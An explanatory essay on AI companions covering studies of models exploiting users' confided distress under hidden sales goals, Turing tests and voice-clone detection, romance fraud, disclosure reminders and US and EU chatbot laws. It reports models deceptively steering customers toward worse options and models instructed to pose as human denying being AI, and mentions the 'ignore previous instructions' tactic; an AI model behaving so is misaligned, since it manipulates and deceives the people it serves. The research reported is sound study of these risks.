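A seller could do more harm by using what people confide. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether 15 models would do this when acting as a company's customer assistant. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no sales goal, then gave it hidden instructions to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all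 20 attempts without the goal, but once it had the goal, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason ("considering how tight things are right now").

Across 540 everyday decisions, 14 of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. To check that the disclosure made the difference, the researchers paired each message with an opposite one, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." With a plain instruction to sell, nine openly available models were 10 percentage points more likely to exploit a message about money trouble than its opposite, and 7 points more likely to exploit one about anxiety. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to did not face extra pressure in these tests. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most about 2% of replies, which suggests that developers can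 largely prevent this behaviour.

The study measured what the models wrote, not what customers bought. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from a chatbot with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the chatbot as helpful. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of 10,101 people, which found that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict how well its manipulation works.

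A companion app may keep a record of a user's troubles for years, and the company behind it could use that record to decide what to sell them and when, perhaps on the night after a breakup. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, so someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but a breakup or a fear of being alone does not obviously belong to any of those. Companion apps have the data and, where they depend on advertising or purchases, a motive to use confessions to sell things, though none of this shows that they already do.

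### An experiment that would isolate the bond

Researchers could recruit people who have used a companion for at least six months, give each of them £10, and randomly assign them to one of four conversations:

- their own companion asks them to give some of the money to a charity
- a new character makes the same request, using the companion's notes about them
- a new character makes the same request without the notes
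- a new character talks about something else

All the characters should run on the same model, be equally warm, and make the same case in messages of the same length. The difference between the last two groups would measure how persuasive the model is, and adding the notes would show what personal data contributes. If people gave more to their own companion than to a new character with the same notes, the bond itself would have made the companion more persuasive.

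If the bond added 0.09 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect that one open conversation had on voters, the study would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers would have to explain the study's purpose afterwards and let people take their money back.

A cheaper test would add one step to a trial like that of Kirk and colleagues, which randomly assigns people to a warm or a cold chatbot for a month. On the last day, the chatbot could ask everyone to donate part of their pay. It could make the same request to a second group using it for the first time that day. Comparing the groups would show whether a month of use made people more likely to agree.

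## Whether people can tell a machine from a human

People who open Replika know they are talking to software, but people who answer a message on a dating site, or on an app like Linky where the sender may be a person or an AI character, often have to guess. In short text conversations with a well-instructed model, people guess no better than chance. They do somewhat better with recordings of cloned voices, and they did much better with the live voice systems of 2025. Little is known about how well they do on live video calls.

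### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 of these games with 126 students and 158 online workers. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. Participants spent half their rounds as interrogators and half as the human who answers.

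A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. GPT-4.5, when the researchers gave it a character to play, won 185 of its 254 games:

185 ÷ 254 ≈ 0.73

The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator mistakes it for the human. A rate of 50% means that people do no better than guessing, and a rate of 20% means that they identify the machine in four games out of five. A rate well above 50% means that people notice a difference between the machine and the human but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

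| Machine | Instructions | Length of game | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Character | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Character | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 5 minutes | 123 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Character | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
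| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Character | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |

The character was a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The minimal instructions were to convince the interrogator that the model was human. They included some background, such as recent news, but no character, and GPT-4.5 won half as often with them. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were making an effort, and they correctly identified it as the machine in about three quarters of the short games. Some of those who mistook it for the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be AI.

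The 73% result shows that people could not pick out the machine even when they knew that exactly one of the two was a machine and their only task was to find it. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is better at being human than humans are. Its opponents were ordinary people with no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched it if they too had pretended to be a slang-using 19-year-old.

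Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 205 online workers and 15-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5, whose win rate of 59% was only just distinguishable from chance. Because both the model and the time limit had changed, this result can't show whether the extra time helped people. LLaMa offers a fairer comparison, since it played under both time limits. Among online workers, its win rate was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People with 15 minutes still did no better than guessing.

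### What people look for, and what works

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the short games, asking about things like the other's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included the questions on knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by pointing to writing style, such as a typo, or to how smoothly the conversation went, though some said they could "just tell".

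Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective for telling a machine from a human. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Both tactics would also seem odd in a conversation with a potential partner.

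Asking a model whether it is an AI is no use if it has been instructed to lie. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the study of romance scams, tested three leading models of the time by telling them to play a human and asking each one five versions of the question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

In the Turing tests, knowledge of language models, frequent use of chatbots and age did not reliably predict who would correctly identify the human. The students were somewhat more accurate than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

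A test with a later model suggests why experience may not help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, the true success rate among judges who decided could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to just over two thirds.

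Judges cited colloquial Finnish 23 times as a sign that a human had written an answer. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, because the casual answer usually came from the machine. In earlier games of this kind, people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, and language was the most reliable giveaway. The Finnish judges were applying a rule that made sense for catching human outsiders, but the machine had mastered slang. Judges who used their knowledge of how language models behave seemed to do better, though the evidence is weak.

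In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models in the American test could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how, since they needed people to write the character for them. The Finnish test weakens that reassurance, because Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to draft its own instructions. These included avoiding "continual friendly validation" and not understanding everything too quickly. An ordinary AI companion validates continually and understands quickly, so it would probably be easier to spot than a model instructed to pass as human.

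People may be better at telling a machine from a human when they share something specific with the person they are supposed to be talking to. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with the finding that questions about human experiences work badly. The difference may be that almost anyone can describe a common experience like being in love, but only a climber is likely to notice that an account of a fall sounds wrong.

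Friends should be best at telling a person from a machine imitating them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chatbot that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the real person and the chatbot simultaneously, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the chatbot competed against a friend imitating the researcher and won seven. Both results are compatible with guessing, but 20 rounds were too few to rule out a success rate of 80%. The rules also barred questions that a suspicious friend would ask, such as what someone had given the researcher for a birthday.

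### Voices and faces

Listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one better than chance but not reliably, even though a voice gives them more cues than text does. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 people clips averaging about five seconds, half of real voices and half of clones from a commercial service. Listeners recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real. They judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so they might do better on a phone call.

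However, a parent who picks up the phone and hears what sounds like a daughter in trouble is not usually listening for a fake. In a second experiment, closer to that situation, Barrington and colleagues asked 304 people whether two clips came from the same speaker, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same voice, participants said it was the same person about 80% of the time.

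Other studies of recorded voices report similar results. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many put human accuracy between 60% and 80%, and find that native speakers of the language do better but people with a background in computing do not. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that short training in what to listen for helps only modestly. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones can sound as real as people but not more so. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that people took AI-generated faces for real more often than photographs of real faces. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings too, which may have made the human voices harder to recognise.

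People did worst with recordings of scam calls. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) were right about only 37.5% of clips, where guessing would give 50%. They mistook humans for machines as well as machines for humans, and an analysis that accounted for a general tendency to answer "human" found almost no ability to tell them apart. Participants with previous phishing training misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, so the training does not seem to have prepared them for this.

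Systems that hold a live spoken conversation were easier to identify as machines. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to recorded conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was a machine. They judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems were almost as coherent as people, but they spoke too regularly, stressed the wrong words and rarely hesitated or breathed. Developers can fix such flaws, and the systems date from 2025, so the result may already be out of date.

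In this test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Regular users may have learned how a voice assistant sounds, whereas a well-instructed text model no longer has an equivalent flaw to learn. Younger listeners also did better, so age may explain some of the difference.

The evidence on video is thinner. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which participants did no better than chance with AI-generated portraits and only slightly better with some videos of people talking. Participants were right at least 80% of the time about fabricated political speeches, perhaps because they knew how the politicians normally looked and sounded. All of these studies used recorded material, but software can now replace a caller's face during a live call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) cites a fraud in which someone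 authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The paper's own 108 live sessions tested automatic checks, not human judgement. The fraud shows that a live fake can work, but one case can't show how many similar attempts fail because somebody notices.

### Dating and romance fraud

A real person on a dating app may be sending messages written by AI. In a 2025 survey by Match Group, the owner of Tinder, and researchers affiliated with the Kinsey Institute, 26% of American singles said they used AI to enhance their dating lives. Some people ask it to polish a message, while others let it write most of their replies. Journalists call the more deceptive uses "chatfishing".

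People probably miss much of the AI writing in the messages they receive. In a 2024 experiment by Chein and colleagues, people correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written a text only 57% of the time, though they were right 78% of the time about social media comments. The senders may not think they are deceiving anyone. A 2026 study of AI-written dating messages found that senders saw the AI as a way to express their "true" self, but recipients who discovered its use felt deceived. The Turing test doesn't cover this kind of deception. A man who has written none of his own messages would pass any check that he is human, but the woman who liked those messages will be meeting someone who didn't write them.

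In romance fraud, the person the victim is talking to may not exist. Participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* trusted a chatbot posing as a human more than they trusted a human partner, and over the week they sent the chatbot 70% to 80% of their messages. This may be partly because the human partners were university staff who chatted as one of their work duties and, unlike the chatbot, could get busy or bored.

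Several participants doubted during the week that they were talking to a person, usually because the chatbot's answers showed so much knowledge. One became suspicious because the answers were so "nice and caring", asked about it, and accepted the explanation. When the chatbot forgot a participant's name, an apology for being forgetful was enough to settle the doubt. Nearly all the participants who had doubts decided that they were talking to a person.

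After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. The researchers attribute this to people reinterpreting oddities in hindsight. That can explain why the answer then felt obvious, but not why so many people got it right, since the researchers hadn't told them which partner was the AI. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The participants had evidently noticed enough clues in a week to tell the two apart, but had no reason to connect those clues until someone raised the question. If so, the Turing tests, in which everyone is on the lookout, may overestimate how well unsuspecting people detect a machine and underestimate how well people detect one when they become suspicious after a long acquaintance.

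For now, most victims of these scams are probably still talking to a human, who may be using AI. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. All 34 whom they interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages that a worker then sent. None described an AI that ran a whole relationship by itself; forced labour was still cheaper. That may change as models become cheaper, since 87% of the staff in one operation handled repetitive text conversations that a model can take over. Automatic filters offered little protection, because affectionate messages look harmless.

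### When people take a human for a machine

People also often mistake humans for machines, though most of the worry is about machines that pass for people. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners called about a third of the real voices artificial. In the test by Li and colleagues, listeners took 13% of human speakers in English and 30% in Chinese for machines. The Finnish judges who chose the answer in slang as the human one also took a real person who had written in standard Finnish for a machine. People who write carefully, or who learned the language at school, may be especially likely to be mistaken for machines, though the Finnish study did not test this.

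Mistaking a person for a machine can do harm. Someone on a dating app who is mistaken for a bot loses a possible partner. On an app that mixes people with AI characters, a user who assumes another person is an AI character might be cruel to them or ignore a genuine plea for help.

How often a suspicion is right depends heavily on how many machines there are. Take a hypothetical user with 1,000 correspondents, of whom 1 in 10 is a machine. Suppose that she catches 60% of the machines and wrongly flags 30% of the humans, which is close to what Barrington and colleagues found for voices:

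- machines she flags: 100 × 0.60 = 60
- humans she flags: 900 × 0.30 = 270
- share of those flagged who are machines: 60 ÷ (60 + 270) ≈ 18%

More than four out of five of the correspondents she suspects of being machines are human. Her suspicion is still some evidence, since it raises the chance that a correspondent is a machine from 10% to 18%. When she does not suspect a correspondent, the chance falls only to 6%, or 40 out of 670. If half of her correspondents were machines, as in most experiments, the same skill would make her suspicions right two times out of three.

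Suppose one in ten of a person's correspondents is a machine, and she flags machines twice as often as humans. Each flag then doubles the odds that a correspondent is a machine, provided it is independent of the earlier ones. The odds start at 1 to 9, so she would need four flags to push them past even, to 16 to 9. In practice, a second look probably helps less than this, because whatever made her suspicious the first time, such as a formal way of writing, is likely to do so again.

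Overall accuracy can overstate how well people tell humans from machines. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined three-minute group chats with AI agents that ran on small, freely available models. The people were 72% accurate at saying who was human, but half of those they named as human were machines. If both figures count individual judgements, answering "machine" every time would also have been 72% accurate.

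If human judgement were the only check on Dennett's "counterfeit people", suspicion would mostly harm honest people, at least while they remain the majority. In the university's article, Jones says people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. That is sound advice if it means withholding money and secrets until one has better evidence, but it is less sound as a reason to accuse anybody, because a feeling that someone is a bot is usually wrong when bots are rare.

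### A test closer to ordinary life

The experiments leave out much of what matters outside the laboratory. The conversations last minutes, participants are told to look for a machine, and half of their partners are usually machines. None of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Jones and Bergen note that nobody knows whether higher stakes, expert knowledge or practice with feedback would make people more accurate.

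Researchers could set up a pen-friend service for volunteers who agree that some partners may be machines. They could randomly assign each volunteer to a group in which either a tenth or half of the partners are AI, without telling them the share. The conversations would run for a month by text or voice. Volunteers would report anything they found odd about a partner each week, but would estimate how likely each partner was to be a machine only at the end. Comparing the weekly reports with the final estimates would show whether people miss the clues or notice them without concluding that the partner is a machine.

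The study would have to report the share of machines caught separately from the share of humans wrongly flagged, because a single accuracy figure combines the two. To measure a catch rate of around 60% to within five percentage points, it would need about 370 conversations with machines. In the group where only a tenth of the partners are AI, that means about 3,700 conversations total. A random half of the volunteers could first practise on short chats and learn after each one whether they were right. Practice might leave people worse off if it raised the catch rate but also made them suspect more humans.

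## Whether knowing it is a machine protects the user

The victim of a romance scam may not know that the partner is a chatbot. Disclosure, or telling people that they are dealing with a machine, corrects that mistake. Most people who use AI companions, such as Replika users, already know they are talking to a machine but may still feel that their companion cares about them. If disclosure protects them, it must do so in some way other than giving them new information.

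Some users know that their companion is software but think it may have feelings. This belief grew among people who used a warm model in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. A message saying that the companion isn't human would not correct it.

### Knowing and feeling at the same time

A sympathetic message can comfort a user before she considers who or what sent it. Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she is waiting for the result of a scan, and the next evening it asks how she slept. She feels looked after. If a friend asked whether the app cared about her, she would say no, but nothing in the conversation raises the question. Similarly, in some visual illusions, two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them the same.

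The host of a KQED programme compares chatbots to stage magicians, who also exploit the gap between what people feel and what they understand. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that quick replies, personal details, memory and repeated contact can make a relationship seem mutual even to users who understand that the system is artificial.

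Some of the comfort of an AI companion involves no illusion, because putting a fear into words can help no matter who reads the words. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people opened up about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine should leave that benefit intact. It could weaken only the comfort that depends on not thinking about a fact they already know.

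### The case for telling people

One argument for disclosure is that someone who confides in a chatbot she believes is human has not consented to give her secrets to a company. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, told Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert* that companion platforms do not have the same legal duties of confidentiality as therapists.

Disclosure also makes fraud harder, because a hidden machine can be very good at winning affection. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner they believed was human. The partner's answers, written in advance, came from either real people or a Google model playing invented students. Students felt closer to the model (4.48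 on a nine-point scale) than to the real people (3.85). The model's answers contained more about emotions and relationships, and students tended to feel closer to partners who revealed more.

People have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, even if not knowing does them no harm. They care who is comforting them, and a company that hides this makes a decision that belongs to the user. In *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), the American consumer group Public Citizen objected to design choices that let chatbots pose as people.

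These arguments support telling users clearly at the start that they are talking to a machine, and answering honestly whenever they ask. They don't require an app to keep reminding a user who already knows, though New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours. The case for repeated reminders depends on the further claim that they keep people from becoming too attached.

### What an AI label changes

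Indirect evidence for that claim comes from experiments in which researchers give everyone the same message but tell some people that a human wrote it and others that an AI did.

An AI label usually makes a message seem less caring. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when the label said a human had written them. The effect was smaller if they suspected that the human had used AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable if they thought it came from an AI.

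Kleinert and colleagues tested whether a label also stops people from growing close to a partner. In their second experiment, with 334 students, those who believed they were dealing with an AI ended at 3.72 on the closeness scale, and those who believed they were dealing with a human at 4.17. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. But closeness increased during the conversation in both groups, by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human one:

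1.03 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 0.85

Students who thought their partner was an AI gained about 85% as much closeness as those who thought it was human. More than half of the final gap in closeness existed before the personal questions began, so the label seems to have affected students' first impressions more than how close they grew afterwards. The conversation lasted 15 minutes. The study excluded anyone with mental health problems, so these students may differ from the companion users who cause most concern.

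An AI label can also make people more comfortable. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 American workers to imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same supportive message, supposedly from a colleague or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (by 0.44 standard deviations) and less anxious (by 0.57). In a second experiment with 1,099 people, some of whom thought the message came from a stranger at a support hotline, the differences were 0.34 for fear of being judged and 0.30 for anxiety. Both experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and concerned a minor, imaginary insult.

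It is less clear whether a label makes people reveal more or less. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. A human name and introduction can apparently encourage people to open up even when they don't believe they are talking to a human.

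Labeling messages as AI-written does little to make them less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. An AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2 points. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the result was not due to people ignoring it.

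Other studies seem to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI. But people's opinion of an argument can differ from its effect on them. The review also describes people who rated a source as less competent after learning it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use its advice. Gallegos and colleagues called their author an "expert AI model", which may have made it seem more authoritative, and they tested a single message rather than a relationship. Their result still makes it doubtful that a label alone would protect a user from a companion's advice.

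### Growing fonder of a known machine

Knowing that a partner is an AI doesn't stop people from coming to think better of it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to one or the other and told them which. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its ability to give emotional support about 0.9 standard deviations higher than before, whichever partner they had wanted.

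Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The study's figures imply that 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted an AI at the start, so most of the gap comes from people who became more willing to choose a human after talking to a stranger, rather than from a pull towards AI. They had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected.

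The study also analysed data from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which everyone knew they were using a chatbot. Daily conversations did shift people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only if the conversations were personal. Without a comparison group that didn't know, we can't tell whether knowing reduced the shift.

### The argument against repeated reminders

In a 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argue that repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders.

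People form strong attachments to companions they know are not human, so knowing does not prevent attachment, but it might still reduce it. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues fits that possibility, since the AI label reduced closeness without preventing it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. If a reminder makes the chatbot seem safer, they may confide more. The findings on fear of judgement support the first part of this argument, as do studies by Shi and colleagues. In those studies, people who preferred an AI expected it to be far less judgmental than a human, while those who preferred a human expected no difference. But someone who already confides in a chatbot because it isn't human may have little reason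 to confide more when reminded of that.

The more serious worry is that reminders could distress users. Laestadius says that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Some users already feel this without a reminder, like the participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* who was sad to be venting to an AI. Such sadness might lead a user to call a friend, but a reminder may only hurt someone who has no friend to call.

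Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, telling a suicidal user that the companion does not exist in this world could encourage them to try to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. One case can't show that a reminder would have this effect, but it is a good reason to word reminders carefully.

The researchers who favour reminders have no trial to support them either. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the team that studied accounts of chatbot addiction on Reddit suggests that reminders within the chat could help, and notes that some users don't know that chatbots are not real. Those users could benefit, though a clear explanation at the start might be enough for many.

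### A trial of periodic reminders

There appears to be no published trial that has randomly assigned companion users to periodic reminders and measured their attachment or the time they spent. Such a trial should recruit people who are about to start using a companion, because research that Guingrich and Graziano cite suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form. The app would tell everyone at the start that the companion is an AI, then randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

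- no further message
- a regular reminder that the companion is not human
- the same reminder, adding that it cannot feel emotion
- an equally frequent message about something else, such as a suggestion to stretch

The last group, which saw a suggestion to stretch, is necessary because any interruption might make people stop chatting. If reminders shortened conversations no more than that suggestion did, the reminders' content would not matter.

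The researchers would need to choose the interval between reminders carefully. A person who chats for 20 minutes a day takes nine days to reach a three-hour reminder. If the timer restarts with every conversation, she will never see one. A trial that used such a timer would mostly measure the reminder's effect on the heaviest users.

Over at least three months, the researchers would measure attachment, time on the app, loneliness and contact with other people. If reminders reduced attachment by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the label reduced closeness among the German students, 250 people per group would probably be enough to detect the effect. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is more realistic for people who already know they are talking to a machine, and detecting it would require over six times as many people.

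The app could also randomly skip some reminders and ask people how they felt ten minutes after each scheduled time. Comparing the same person's mood with and without a reminder would show whether reminders lower it, and whether they lower it more during emotional conversations. People with recent suicidal thoughts should not take part, so the trial could not test the most extreme fear about reminders.

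### Alternatives to a timed reminder

An app could instead tell users that they are talking to a machine when they ask or seem confused. A child who puts ChatGPT in the same category as his grandparents needs an explanation, and a person with dementia who has forgotten what she is talking to may need one too. The chatbot would have to detect the confusion, and might mistake role-play for it. Answering honestly when asked is simpler, but a fraudster will instruct the chatbot to lie.

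Researchers disagree about when to remind users that an AI companion is a machine. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment is most likely to grow. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most harm in those conversations. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to explain that the companion is a machine before such a conversation than during one.

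A session limit restricts how long people talk, whatever they believe about the chatbot. It might therefore help a user whom reminders don't affect, but it could also cut someone off during a crisis or send them to another app. As with reminders, there seems to be no published trial of session limits on companion apps.

The best indirect evidence supports changing how the companion talks. In the British trial, people who used a cold model for a month reported less attachment than those who used a warm one, and all of them knew they were talking to an AI. The cold models differed from the warm ones in several ways, so the trial doesn't show that removing claims of emotion would be enough. Frei and Sparzynski suggest limiting invented life stories and simulated confessions as well, while leaving enough of the character for people to enjoy.

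Such a change would also make reminders that the companion has no feelings more consistent with the rest of the product. At present, the company's marketing or the character's next message may contradict them. De Freitas and colleagues quote a Replika advertisement that promises to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". A companion could still remember the woman's scan and ask how she slept, without claiming that it had lain awake all night worrying about her.

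## Laws on disclosure, design and age checks

Lawmakers began by requiring companies to tell users that a companion is a machine. They have since started to regulate what it may say to a child, what it may remember and how companies must check ages. In the United States, states are doing most of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companions by September. Only those in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect, and the other nine start in 2027. The results of these laws are still much harder to judge than their wording.

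### Telling users that it is a machine

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, protects users of any age. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), a company must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours. State assembly member Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the interruption can stop people from becoming attached to something they know is an AI, but no published trial seems to have tested this.

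The law defines AI companions narrowly. According to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system counts as a companion only if it uses what it remembers to personalise conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that never asked such questions might not be covered. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT. Companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

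California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives adults less protection. It requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test. A company could argue that nobody who downloads Replika is misled. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have required reminders for everyone and restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, but legislators dropped both provisions.

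SB 243 gives companies extra duties towards users they know to be minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. But a second Californian act, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, deletes these protections. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. For the six months in between, neither act appears to require reminders for a 13-year-old or specific measures to keep a companion from sending him sexual content. Legislators probably did not intend this gap, and other laws still apply, including those against child sexual abuse material.

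The European Union's AI Act requires only one notice, under Article 50(1), which says companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction at the latest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer, the Digital Omnibus, delayed only the duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, that delay ended on 2 December, so all of Article 50 now applies. FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

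A company may skip the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI, according to wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, which Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes as non-binding. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines treat AI companions, which would include Replika, as covered by Article 50(1). Gleiss Lutz reports that the standard for "obvious" is particularly high if the audience includes minors or elderly people. DLA Piper (2026) adds that a company cannot comply by burying the notice in its terms and conditions or vaguely calling the chatbot an "assistant". The rule should help most on apps that mix people with AI characters, such as Linky.

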